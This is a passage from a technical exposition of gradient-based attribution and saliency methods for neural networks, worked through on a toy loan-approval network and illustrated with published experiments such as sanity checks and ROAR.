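A ranking that matches known chemistry is reassuring about the classifier, but a gradient describes the model, not the world. Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz argue that accurate networks all have the same derivatives, however they were trained. In their test, networks with enough hidden units gave almost identical results when trained from 50 random starts. But the inputs were generated at random, so a network could not use one input in place of another.

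In the bank's records, a landline can stand in for collateral, so changing the collateral weight in h1 from 1.9 to 0.9 and the landline weight from 0.1 to 1.1 leaves every output on those records unchanged. For the approved applicants, though, the derivative for collateral falls from 3.8 to 1.8 and the derivative for the landline rises from 0.2 to 2.2. The two networks are equally accurate on the records, but the gradient ranks the landline above collateral only in the changed one.

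### Small changes and large ones

Each input to the loan network is either true or false, so a customer is more likely to ask what would happen if one of them were different. The table compares the derivative for each input with the actual change in y when that input flips between 0 and 1.

| Applicant | | Income | Collateral | Landline | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,0,0), y = 1.7 | Derivative | 4.2 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
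| | Change if flipped | −2.2 | −2.2 | +0.2 | −2.7 |
| (1,1,0,1), y = −1.0 | Derivative | 4.5 | 3.8 | 0.2 | −6 |
| | Change if flipped | −2.5 | −2.2 | +0.2 | +2.7 |
| (1,0,0,0), y = −0.5 | Derivative | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Change if flipped | 0 | +2.2 | 0 | −2.7 |

For the approved applicant in the first row, default ranks last, yet a default would change y more than any other fact and lose them the loan. This happens because h2 stays off until the default score reaches 0.55. Up to that point y doesn't change, and beyond it y falls at a rate of 6, for a total drop of 6 × 0.45 = 2.7. The derivative of 0 is correct at the starting point but doesn't reflect the threshold further on, which is known as the problem of locality.

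Because a derivative is local, it can also overstate the effect of losing an input. Losing either income or collateral lowers y by 2.2, rather than the 4.2 or 3.8 their derivatives suggest, because h1 switches off partway and y stops falling. The two facts are equally necessary, so income's higher rank makes no difference to this applicant.

For the applicant with income alone, (1,0,0,0), both hidden units are off and the whole gradient is 0, so it doesn't rank the inputs, even though adding collateral would secure the loan. A unit is saturated when its activation function is flat around its current total, so that small changes have no effect. A ReLU unit is flat whenever it is off, and a sigmoid is nearly flat at both ends.

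A sigmoid at the output causes a related problem. When it converts y into a probability p, it multiplies every derivative by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.0001 when p is 0.9999. The ranking within a single case stays the same, but the most confident decisions contribute almost nothing to an average over many cases. Simonyan and colleagues avoid this in their maps by using the class score instead of the probability computed from it.

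The gradient is 0 where the probability of a class peaks, even though moving either way lowers the probability. For such points, Baehrens and colleagues suggest using second derivatives to find the direction in which the probability curves most. This identifies the relevant input but not whether to raise or lower it. They acknowledge that the method fails where the probability is completely flat. It also fails for the score of a ReLU network, which is linear within each region and so has second derivatives of 0 there.

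Changing the input by a large amount and running the network again avoids relying on the local slope. Zeiler and Fergus did this in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* by covering parts of an image and observing the classifier's output. This takes a separate run for each part. For the loan network, the equivalent is setting a fact to 0. This would still miss the importance of default for the approved applicant, because that applicant's default is already 0.

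### Why a gradient can't represent "income and collateral"

Even where no unit is saturated, a gradient can't distinguish "and" from "or". At (1,1,0,0), income and collateral have derivatives of 4.2 and 3.8. If another bank used the same network but with a bias of −1.25 in h1 instead of −2.9, it would approve any applicant without a default who has income or collateral. For the applicant who has both, h1 is on and h2 is off, so the gradient is again (4.2, 3.8, 0.2, 0).

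The two formulas differ only in the constant, which is −6.3 for the first bank and −3.0 for the second. With −6.3, neither 4.2 nor 3.8 alone makes y positive, so the applicant needs both facts. With −3.0, either is enough. The constant determines how the inputs combine, but the gradient omits it. The rule "if income and collateral and not default, then approve" shows how they combine by joining income and collateral with "and".

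In networks with smooth activation functions, second derivatives can show that one input's effect depends on another. According to Pizarroso Gonzalo, Gevrey and colleagues (2006) used them on a network that predicted where trout spawn, to find interactions between ten features of the river habitat. In a ReLU network, the dependence appears only as a sudden change in the gradient from one region to the next. For example, the derivative with respect to income is 0 at (1,0,0,0) and 4.2 at (1,1,0,0).

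### Gradient times input

A common variant multiplies each derivative by the value of its input. For (1,1,0,0), this gives 4.2 for income, 3.8 for collateral and 0 for the other two facts. The variant is meant to measure how much each input contributes to the output, rather than how much a small change in that input would affect it.

The scores no longer depend on the scale of an input. If the bank records collateral as a percentage, the derivative is 0.038 and the input is 100, so the score is still 3.8. But the scores add up to 8.0, while y is 1.7. The difference of −6.3 is the constant, which comes from the biases: 2 × (−2.9) for h1 and −0.5 for the output. In a ReLU network without biases, the constant is 0 and the scores add up to the output exactly. Otherwise, the analyst has to decide whether to divide the constant among the inputs or leave it unassigned.

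A more serious problem is that any input with a value of 0 gets a score of 0, however much the decision depends on it. Suppose the bank replaces "past default" with "clean record", which is 1 when there is no default, and adjusts the weights so that every output stays the same. For the applicant with income, collateral and a default, the default used to score −6 × 1 = −6. The clean record has a derivative of 6 and a value of 0, so it scores 0. The explanation no longer shows the reason for the refusal, although the bank has only recorded the same fact differently. Black pixels in an image also score 0 if the network codes black as 0.

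### Gradients for text

Unlike a pixel, which can be made slightly brighter or darker, a word can't be changed by a small amount, so the output has no gradient with respect to it. Language models begin by replacing each token with its embedding, a list of numbers learned in training, and researchers take the gradient with respect to those numbers instead.

This gives hundreds or thousands of derivatives for each token, but ranking the tokens requires a single score for each. One option is the length of the gradient vector (the square root of the sum of the squared derivatives), which is never negative. Another is gradient times input, which multiplies each derivative by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the results. If a token has the embedding (2, −1) and the gradient there is (0.5, 1.0), the length is about 1.1, but gradient times input is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 1.0 = 0. The token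 may therefore rank high by the first score and last by the second.

A slightly altered embedding usually doesn't correspond to any token, so these scores describe the model's response to inputs it never receives. Multiplying the gradient by the difference between two tokens' embeddings gives an estimate of the effect of replacing one token with the other. If the new token has the embedding (0, 3), the difference is (−2, 4) and the predicted change in the output is −2 × 0.5 + 4 × 1.0 = 3. But the embeddings may be far enough apart that the replacement switches many units on or off, and the estimate can then be as wrong as the derivative of 0 for a past default.

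## Repairs to the plain gradient: path integrals, averaging and relevance propagation

Later methods try to repair three faults in the plain gradient. It can be 0 for an input that matters, it can change sharply between nearly identical images, and multiplying it by the input gives scores that don't add up to the output. These methods still give one score per input, which limits what they can show about inputs that act together.

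### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, collect gradients along a whole path instead of at a single point. The analyst chooses a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. The path is the straight line from x′ to the actual input x, and the score for input i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂y/∂xᵢ dα, with the derivative taken at x′ + α(x − x′)

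The integral is the average derivative along the line, as α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input.

For the approved applicant (1,1,0,0) and the baseline (0,0,0,0), income and collateral both equal α along the line. The total in h1 is 4α − 2.9, which is positive only when α is above 0.725. The derivative for income is therefore 0 for the first 72.5% of the line and 4.2 for the rest, so income scores 4.2 × 0.275 = 1.155. Collateral scores 3.8 × 0.275 = 1.045. The landline and default don't change along the line, so they score 0.

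The scores add up to 2.2, which is also the change in y, from −0.5 to 1.7. This property, called completeness, holds for any baseline. Because of it, an input can still get a nonzero score when the function is flat at the end of the path. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 and stays there once x reaches 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, but the integrated gradient from a baseline of 0 is 1.

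Software approximates the integral by computing the gradient at evenly spaced points along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct one, though a translation model needed up to 1,000. The error can be measured because completeness determines the correct total. For the loan applicant, that total is 2.2; ten points give 2.4, and 100 points give 2.24.

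The case for the method rests on a list of axioms, or properties that any attribution should have:

- **Sensitivity.** If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero score. A feature that never affects the output gets 0.
- **Implementation invariance.** Two networks that compute the same function get the same scores, whatever their internal structure.
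- **Linearity.** If a network's output is a weighted sum of two other networks' outputs, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.
- **Completeness.** The scores add up to the change in output from the baseline.
- **Symmetry.** Two features that play the same role and have the same values get the same score.

Among methods that use a single path, only the straight line satisfies them all. The choice of path strongly affects the attributions. If income rises from 0 to 1 before collateral does, collateral gets the whole 2.2, because income has no effect without collateral. If collateral rises first, income gets the whole 2.2.

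The Shapley value from game theory averages over all such orders, which gives 1.1 to each and also satisfies the axioms. The two methods can disagree much more than this. If a function returns the smaller of two numbers, and the baseline is (0,0) and the input (1,3), integrated gradients assign the whole output to the first number, while the Shapley value splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

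The method has helped to find faults in networks. In a model that sorts questions by the type of answer they need, the scores picked out sensible phrases such as "how many", but also showed that the name "Charles" counted towards a yes-or-no answer. In a chemistry model, several atoms with different neighbours had identical scores. Sundararajan and colleagues traced this to a flaw in the architecture, which did not fully combine information about atoms with information about atom pairs.

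The scores still don't show whether the network's rule is "and" or "or". For the bank that approves anyone with income or collateral (h1 bias −1.25), the same applicant and baseline give scores of 2.89 for income and 2.61 for collateral. These are larger because y rises by 5.5 instead of 2.2, but income's share is 52.5% at both banks. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between inputs or the logic of the network.

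### Choosing a baseline

Default scored 0 for the approved applicant because the baseline also had no default. With a past defaulter as the baseline, it ranks first.

| Baseline | Income | Collateral | Default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing on record (0,0,0,0) | 1.155 | 1.045 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Only a past default (0,0,0,1) | 1.30 | 1.045 | 2.86 | 5.2 |
| Average of the two | 1.23 | 1.045 | 1.43 | 3.7 |

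In the second row, default falls from 1 to 0 along the path, and h2 stays on for the first 47.6% of it. The derivative over that stretch is −6, so the score for default is (0 − 1) × (−6) × 0.476 = 2.86. The positive score means the absence of a default raised y.

Both rows are correct, but they use different baselines. The first explains why the bank treats this applicant better than someone with nothing on record, and the second explains why it treats them better than a defaulter. Scores are therefore hard to interpret without a stated baseline.

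Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has an output near 0 and contains no signal. On the loan network, this favours the first baseline, where y is −0.5 rather than −3.5, although that baseline hides the importance of a clean record. An output near 0 isn't enough, because someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until its score for "elephant" is 0. The attribution scores would then partly reflect the alteration.

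Setting every input to 0 isn't a neutral choice either. If the bank's input is "clean record" instead of "past default", the all-zero baseline represents a defaulter, and the scores switch from the first row to the second. Black pixels still score 0 if the baseline is a black image. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues use an all-zero embedding, which doesn't correspond to any token. They argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings.

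The analyst can also average the scores over several baselines. The averaged scores then add up to the output minus the average baseline output, as *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows. For the two loan baselines, the total is 1.7 − (−2.0) = 3.7. Averaging makes the result depend less on any one baseline, but the analyst still has to choose the baselines.

### SmoothGrad

Saliency maps often look noisy, with large derivatives scattered across pixels that seem irrelevant. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggest that this is partly because the gradient fluctuates over tiny distances. They altered an image so slightly that it looked the same and the network still classified it correctly, but one pixel's derivatives changed considerably. They therefore average the gradient over n copies of the image with random noise added:

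SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × the sum of the gradients at x + noise

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" averages the gradient maps of many copies of an image, each with added random noise of mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The maps improved little beyond 50 copies, so the method needs about 50 backward passes. The clearest maps came from a σ of 10–20% of the range of pixel values, although the best level varied from image to image.

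The noise level determines how far from the input the method samples gradients. The table shows the gradient for the approved loan applicant, averaged over a very large number of noisy copies.

| σ | Income | Collateral | Landline | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain gradient) | 4.2 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 4.09 | 3.70 | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 0.5 | 3.32 | 2.97 | 0.16 | −0.82 |

With σ = 0.2, h2 switches on in only 0.3% of the copies, so default still looks irrelevant. With σ = 0.5, it switches on in 14%, and default rises to third place. But the average now includes gradients from applicants very different from the one being explained.

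Many of the copies are also impossible because they contain values outside the range from 0 to 1. All four of the applicant's values are at one end of that range, so each has about an even chance of leaving it, and only about one copy in 16 stays within it. *AdaptGrad* (2024) identifies such out-of-range samples as a source of noise in SmoothGrad's maps and measures their share at up to 12.62% in a simple experiment.

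Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye and found that, in 200 random images, SmoothGrad highlighted the object more coherently than plain or integrated gradients did. They acknowledge that the scattered pixels could be important to the network, in which case smoothing would remove accurate information. Averaging doesn't reveal interactions either. When noise switches h1 off, the derivatives for income and collateral fall to zero together, whether the bank requires both or only one.

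### Layer-wise relevance propagation

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduces layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The method divides the output score among the units in the last hidden layer, then divides each unit's share among its inputs, and so on. A conservation rule requires the shares, called relevance, to add up to the output score in every layer.

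In the basic rule, unit k passes its relevance R_k back in proportion to what each input contributed to its total:

relevance passed from k to i = R_k × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σ_h a_h w_hk

where aᵢ is the activation of unit i, wᵢₖ is the weight from i to k, and the sum covers all of k's inputs. For the approved applicant, h2 is off, so h1 receives the whole score of 1.7. Income supplied 2.1 of the 4.0 in weighted inputs to h1 and gets 0.89. Collateral gets the other 0.81.

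The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. For the applicant with a past default, (1,1,0,1), y is −1.0, and the hidden units contribute 2.2 and −2.7, which add up to −0.5. Dividing each contribution by −0.5 and multiplying by y gives h1 a relevance of 4.4 and h2 a relevance of −5.4, both much larger in magnitude than y. If the contributions cancelled completely, the rule would divide by zero.

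The stabilised form, or ε-rule, includes the bias b_k in the unit's total and adds a small number ε with the same sign:

relevance passed from k to i = R_k × aᵢwᵢₖ / (z_k + ε × sign(z_k)), where z_k = Σ_h a_h w_hk + b_k

The bias and ε absorb part of the relevance, so conservation holds only if we include their shares in the total. For the approved applicant, when ε is negligible, the inputs get the same scores as with gradient times input, and the biases get the remaining −6.3.

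*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) proves that the ε-rule and gradient times input always agree when ReLU is the only activation function. The ε-rule amounts to the usual backward pass with each slope replaced by the unit's output divided by its total input, f(z)/z. For ReLU, this ratio always equals the slope, so in these networks the ε-rule misses the same effects as gradient times input.

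With a sigmoid, the slope differs from the ratio of output to total input. When the total input is 0.01, the slope is about 0.25 and the ratio is about 50. Ancona and colleagues found that, with sigmoid units, the ε-rule concentrates its scores on a few inputs and fails to give meaningful results.

Conservation alone doesn't make an explanation faithful. If each of the four facts received 0.425, the total would still be 1.7, even though the landline and default contributed nothing to the score. Bach and colleagues stress that conservation allows many different solutions, and they add a rough requirement that inputs with larger contributions should get more relevance. They also want negative relevance to mark evidence against the answer. When they explained the score for "6" on an image of a handwritten 2, the lower part of the digit had positive relevance, and the upper arc, which a 6 lacks,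 had negative relevance.

### Deriving the rules from Taylor expansion

Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, offer a more principled way to choose a rule. A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a point by its value there, its derivatives and higher-order terms. They expand around a root point x̃, an input similar to x at which the output is 0, and keep only the first-order terms:

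Rᵢ = (∂y/∂xᵢ at x̃) × (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

A good root point for a photograph of a building would be the same scene with the building blurred out. For the approved loan applicant, if the landline and default stay fixed, the nearest root has an income score of 0.78 and a collateral score of 0.80. Income then gets 4.2 × 0.22, or about 0.93, and collateral gets 3.8 × 0.20, or about 0.77.

Finding the nearest root of a large network is slow and doesn't always succeed. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore applies the expansion to one unit at a time, where a root is easy to find. Different choices of root lead to different LRP rules. If inputs can take any value, choosing the nearest root distributes a unit's relevance in proportion to the squared weights. If inputs can't be negative, another choice leads to the z⁺-rule, which is the basic rule without the negative weights.

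The z⁺-rule is stable because positive and negative contributions can't cancel, but it can't represent evidence against an answer. To explain why the bank refused the applicant with a default, we can apply the rule to the refusal score, −y = 1.0. It sends all of the relevance through h2 to default. This identifies the reason for the refusal but omits that income and collateral counted in the applicant's favour. Ancona and colleagues report that the assumption of no negative evidence was false for the tasks they studied.

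Montavon and colleagues drop the higher-order terms because most of them involve several pixels and are hard to divide among those pixels. For example, if the output is x1 × x2 and is expanded around (0,0), both first-order terms are 0 and the whole output is in the product term. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) classifies gradient times input and the ε-rule as methods that leave out such interaction terms.

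### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT combines LRP's backward pass with a baseline. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje introduced it in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) partly to pass back a signal where the gradient is 0. It runs the network on both the input and the baseline, then replaces each slope in the backward pass with the average slope between the two:

(f(z) − f(z̄)) / (z − z̄)

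where z is the unit's total for the input and z̄ its total for the baseline. This is the Rescale rule. From the baseline (0,0,0,0) to the approved applicant, the total in h1 goes from −2.9 to 1.1 and its activation from 0 to 1.1, so the average slope is 1.1 / 4.0 = 0.275. Income scores 2 × 0.275 × 2.1 = 1.155, the same as with integrated gradients. The two methods agree for every baseline on this network because it has only one hidden layer, and DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass.

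In deeper networks, the product of the average slopes can differ from the average slope of the whole path. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks that always give the same output:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

From the baseline (0,0) to the input (3,1), the output of both networks rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives attributions of 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. The Rescale rule gives the same attributions for f but 2 and −1 for g, so it violates implementation invariance.

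Sundararajan and colleagues make the same objection to LRP, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) repeats it. But the objection can't apply to the ε-rule in a ReLU network, where the rule reduces to gradient times input, which depends only on the function. It is also weaker for a reader who wants to know how a particular network reaches its answer, since f and g compute that answer differently.

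DeepLIFT has a second rule, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative contributions separately. It can reveal some dependencies that other methods miss, but it still gives one score per input.

The Rescale rule can also fail when a network multiplies two activations. Ancona and colleagues use the example ReLU(x1 − 1) × ReLU(x2). At (2,1) the output is 1, but the rule attributes 1 to each input, for a total of 2. Integrated gradients attribute 0.75 to x1 and 0.25 to x2, which add up to the output of 1.

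### Attention and normalisation in transformers

Transformers multiply activations in every attention head. A head's output is a sum of "values", numbers that it copies from other positions, each multiplied by an attention weight that also depends on the text. If a weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4, the result is 2, but gradient times input attributes 2 to the weight and 2 to the value, a total of 4.

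The weights come from softmax, a function that turns the head's comparison scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Even if every score is 0, softmax returns equal positive weights, so part of its output doesn't come from its inputs.

Normalisation layers such as LayerNorm cause the opposite problem. They make relevance disappear, because doubling every activation leaves their output unchanged. Suppose a layer divides (3, 4) by its length, 5, to get (0.6, 0.8). For the first output, gradient times input gives 0.384 to the 3 and −0.384 to the 4, which add up to 0 instead of the output's value of 0.6.

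One remedy is to treat the attention weights and the rescaling factor as constants, as Ali and colleagues did in 2022. Each head is then an ordinary weighted sum, so the usual rules apply. *RelP* (2025) also holds the attention weights constant when it scores a language model's internal components to find circuits. But a method that holds them constant can't explain why a head attended to a particular token. In the quotation-mark circuit described earlier, it would credit the unit that records the type of mark and miss the unit that leads the head to the mark.

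Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, instead pass relevance through the attention weights. For softmax, they use a first-order Taylor expansion that includes a bias term:

Rᵢ = xᵢ × (R′ᵢ − sᵢ × ΣR′)

where xᵢ is the comparison score for token i, sᵢ is its attention weight, R′ᵢ is the relevance that arrives at that weight and ΣR′ is the total. Suppose two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, and therefore weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If a relevance of 1 arrives at the first weight and none at the second, the first score gets 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24, and the hidden bias absorbs the other 0.76. Achtibat and colleagues accept this loss because forcing strict conservation through softmax can make the scores numerically unstable.

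AttnLRP splits a product's relevance equally between its factors, so in the earlier example the weight and the value get 1 each. The total is now correct, but the equal split is a convention. It can't show that the output needed both factors, or that one was unusual while the other was the same in every text.

For normalisation layers, *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) assigns each output's relevance entirely to the matching input. In the example, the 3 gets the full 0.6. This restores conservation but ignores the influence of the 4, without which the output would have been 1.

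Many transformers encode a token's position as numbers added to its embedding. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) proves that conservation fails for such models if the explanation ignores the relevance of these numbers. Its rules assign relevance to positions as well as tokens. This matters in tasks such as copying the third word, where the answer depends on both a word's position and its identity.

Other work makes relevance propagation easier to run. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) computes a version of AttnLRP as the input times a modified gradient, which takes one backward pass. DynamicLRP, from *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025), defines rules for basic operations such as addition and matrix multiplication instead of for whole layers. These rules covered 31,464 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models for images, text and audio, without special code for each model. Even with this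 coverage, the rules can give misleading scores.

Achtibat and colleagues report that AttnLRP was more faithful than other methods, including perturbation-based ones, on vision transformers and the language models LLaMA 2, Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5. AttnLRP also scores inputs and internal units in a single backward pass, whereas perturbation methods need separate runs for each layer.

*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) tested LRP on transformers that process gene activity data, masking genes in order of their scores. LRP was the most faithful method on every architecture. It was compared with methods including attention rollout, which averages each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix and multiplies the results together. Attention rollout's faithfulness ranged from −0.002 to 0.885, where higher is better. Because attention rollout uses only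 the attention weights, it gives the same result for every possible answer and can't show which tokens favoured one answer over another.

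## Experiments and theorems that test gradient rankings

The objection to attention rollout is that its scores stay the same whatever the answer. Any method can be tested in a similar way, by comparing its maps for a trained network and for one with random weights. If the maps look the same, they can't depend on anything the network learned.

### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, applied this test to image classifiers. They replaced the output layer's weights with random numbers, then those of each layer below in turn, until no learned weights remained. This took 17 stages on Inception v3, a photograph classifier. After each stage, they made new saliency maps for the same images and compared them with the original maps.

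The plain-gradient and GradCAM maps both changed, as they should. GradCAM uses the last convolutional layer, where the units form groups and each group responds to one pattern wherever it appears in the image. GradCAM weights each group's activations by the average gradient of the class score with respect to them, adds up the groups and keeps the positive values to produce a coarse heat map.

Maps from guided backpropagation stayed the same on every architecture and dataset. This method combines the gradient with the deconvolutional network, so a signal passes back through a ReLU unit only if the unit was on and the signal is positive. Like the deconvolutional network, it therefore can't show that the bank refused an applicant because of a past default. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM map by the guided backpropagation map, also failed the test.

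The maps that failed resemble the output of an edge detector, an image filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. Adebayo and colleagues use a tiny network to explain how edges can appear in these maps. The network applies one 3×3 filter across an image, passes the results through ReLU and adds them up. For a given filter, a pixel's gradient depends only on which of the units around it are on. In a uniform area the same units are on everywhere, so every pixel gets the same value. At an edge the pattern is different, so the edge shows up even if the filter's weights are random. They suggest, without proving it, that something similar happens in deeper networks.

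In a second experiment, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing until the networks had memorised at least 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images. The gradient, SmoothGrad and GradCAM maps changed substantially, but guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of each digit. A map that traces a digit is therefore not evidence that the network can recognise digits.

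### Deciding whether a map has changed

For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on how Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity. The outline of a bird was still visible in the maps after several stages of randomization. The rank correlation between the old and new maps also stayed high when they ignored the signs of the scores, but when they kept the signs, it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

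The loan network shows how this can happen. Suppose randomizing its weights changes the gradient for the applicant (1,1,0,0) from (4.2, 3.8, 0.2, 0) to (−1.5, 0.6, 2.0, −0.9). Gradient times input then changes from (4.2, 3.8, 0, 0) to (−1.5, 0.6, 0, 0).

| Rank correlation, before and after | Signs ignored | Signs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | −0.4 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | −0.33 |

Two of the applicant's inputs are zero, so gradient times input is zero for them whatever the weights are. Black backgrounds in images produce zeros for the same reason.

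Sundararajan and Taly make both points in *A Note about* (2018), a reply to a workshop paper by Adebayo and others, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs and left out pixels whose score is zero because of the baseline, the integrated gradients of random and trained networks were uncorrelated. Adebayo and colleagues also found no correlation once they kept the signs, so the two sides disagree less than it seems. They still worry that an analyst looking at the picture could mistake a random network's map for a trained network's. Sundararajan and Taly accept that it is unclear how viewers interpret such differences.

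These experiments also use SSIM, which compares two images patch by patch. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) proves that unrelated random maps get the lowest expected SSIM. A method that ignored the network and returned fresh noise each time would therefore pass with the best possible score, and noisy gradient maps have an advantage for the same reason. The scores can't be used to rank the methods that pass, though the test can expose a method that ignores the weights.

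The choice of images also affects the results. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that each contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the answer, and both gave visibly different maps for a random network. So guided backpropagation can depend on what a network learned, but its failure on ordinary images is still a good reason not to rely on it there.

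Researchers still use the test, but more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it only as a complementary check because of its known shortcomings. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes a refinement that averages the results over noisy copies of each input. Small scoring conventions can still determine which methods pass. *Playing the network backward* (2026) counts a completely uniform map as having no similarity to the original. LIME produces uniform maps for a fully random ResNet-50, so it gets a perfect score. This seems fair, since the random network's output no longer depends on the parts of the image that LIME varies.

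### Different maps for the same predictions

The reverse test changes the network but not its answers, so the map arguably shouldn't change. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two digit classifiers with identical outputs, one with pixels coded from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Their gradient maps are identical, but gradient times input and integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline give different maps, just as both methods' scores changed when the bank coded a clean record instead of a past default. Integrated gradients give matching maps if the baseline is a black image in both codings.

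Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that even the plain gradient can change while every prediction stays the same. A classifier typically computes one score, or logit, for each class, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change them. That amount can be any function of the input, and its gradient is then added to every logit's gradient.

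Suppose the loan network had two logits, y for approval and 0 for refusal. Adding 10 x3 to both would leave every probability unchanged, but the gradient of the approval logit at (1,1,0,0) would become (4.2, 3.8, 10.2, 0), which ranks the landline, x3, first. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) confirms on an image classifier that someone can alter a network so that its attribution maps mislead while its predictions stay the same.

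The gradient of the difference between two logits avoids this problem because the added function cancels out. The gradient of the probability avoids it too, but is close to zero for confident predictions. Srinivas and Fleuret also show that the gradient of the loss can change a lot even when the loss barely changes. Adding 0.001 × sin(10,000 x) to the loss changes its value by at most 0.001 but its slope by up to 10.

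These arguments show what is possible, but not why the maps of ordinary networks often look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret propose that the logits also contain an implicit model of what images of each class look like, and that the gradient reflects this model. They trained versions of ResNet-18 to strengthen or weaken the implicit model. Strengthening it made the maps better at identifying pixels the network could do without, and weakening it made them worse. This fits their explanation, although the changes to training could have improved the maps in other ways.

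### Deleting and inserting pixels

A more direct test is to remove the inputs that a ranking puts first and observe the output. *RISE* (2018) defines two such scores. For the deletion score, the researcher removes pixels in order, starting with the highest-ranked, plots the probability of the class and measures the area under the curve. A small area is good because the probability fell early. If the probability goes from 0.9 to 0.2 when half the pixels are gone and 0.1 when all are gone, the area is 0.35. If it is still 0.8 at the halfway point, the area is 0.65. For the insertion score, the researcher adds pixels to an uninformative image in the same order, and a large area is good.

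However, a photograph full of grey holes is unlike the images the network was trained on. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, and the accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. But new networks trained on images with 90% of the pixels missing reached 63.5%. The remaining pixels therefore still contained most of what a network needs, and the original network failed largely because it had never been trained on such images. The problem is probably smaller for language models trained to fill in masked words, because their training text already contains gaps.

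According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion is the better of the two scores because it starts from the real image, while insertion starts from a black one, which is far from the image being explained. In the paper's experiments, sharper maps did better on deletion and coarser ones did better on insertion. The paper also introduces its own method, which scores best on deletion, so its preference for that score isn't entirely neutral.

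Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring changes in probability or accuracy rather than in the logit, because of the logit's ambiguity described above. They also tested whether a map has to come from the network it explains. They ranked pixels with the gradients of the networks whose implicit image model they had strengthened, then deleted the lowest-ranked pixels from the inputs to an ordinary network. These rankings did better than those from the ordinary network's own gradients. A ranking can therefore earn a good deletion score by predicting how a network responds to missing pixels, without reflecting the details of that network. Some networks, such as Zhang's pruned models, lose confidence whatever the order of deletion, so tests on them also need a random order for comparison.

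### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues designed ROAR ("remove and retrain"), a test in which missing pixels are no longer unfamiliar to the network. They ranked the pixels of every training and test image, replaced the top 10% to 90% with the average colour, and trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on the altered images. If a ranking has found the important pixels, these networks should do badly. They trained five networks for each setting and included two rankings that don't depend on the network, a random one and a standard edge filter.

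They tested three basic methods and several ways of combining noisy copies. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each noisy gradient before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the noisy gradients. The table shows the accuracy of the retrained networks when 90% of the pixels are missing, so a lower number means a better ranking.

| Ranking | ImageNet (1,000 classes) | Food 101 (dishes) | Birdsnap (birds) |
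|---|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 76.7% | 84.5% | 66.7% |
| Random | 63.5% | 68.4% | 38.1% |
| Edge filter | 65.9% | 69.6% | 44.3% |
| Gradient | 66.8% | 78.4% | 56.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% | 80.9% | 60.3% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% | 75.7% | 59.8% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1% | 8.3% | 12.4% |
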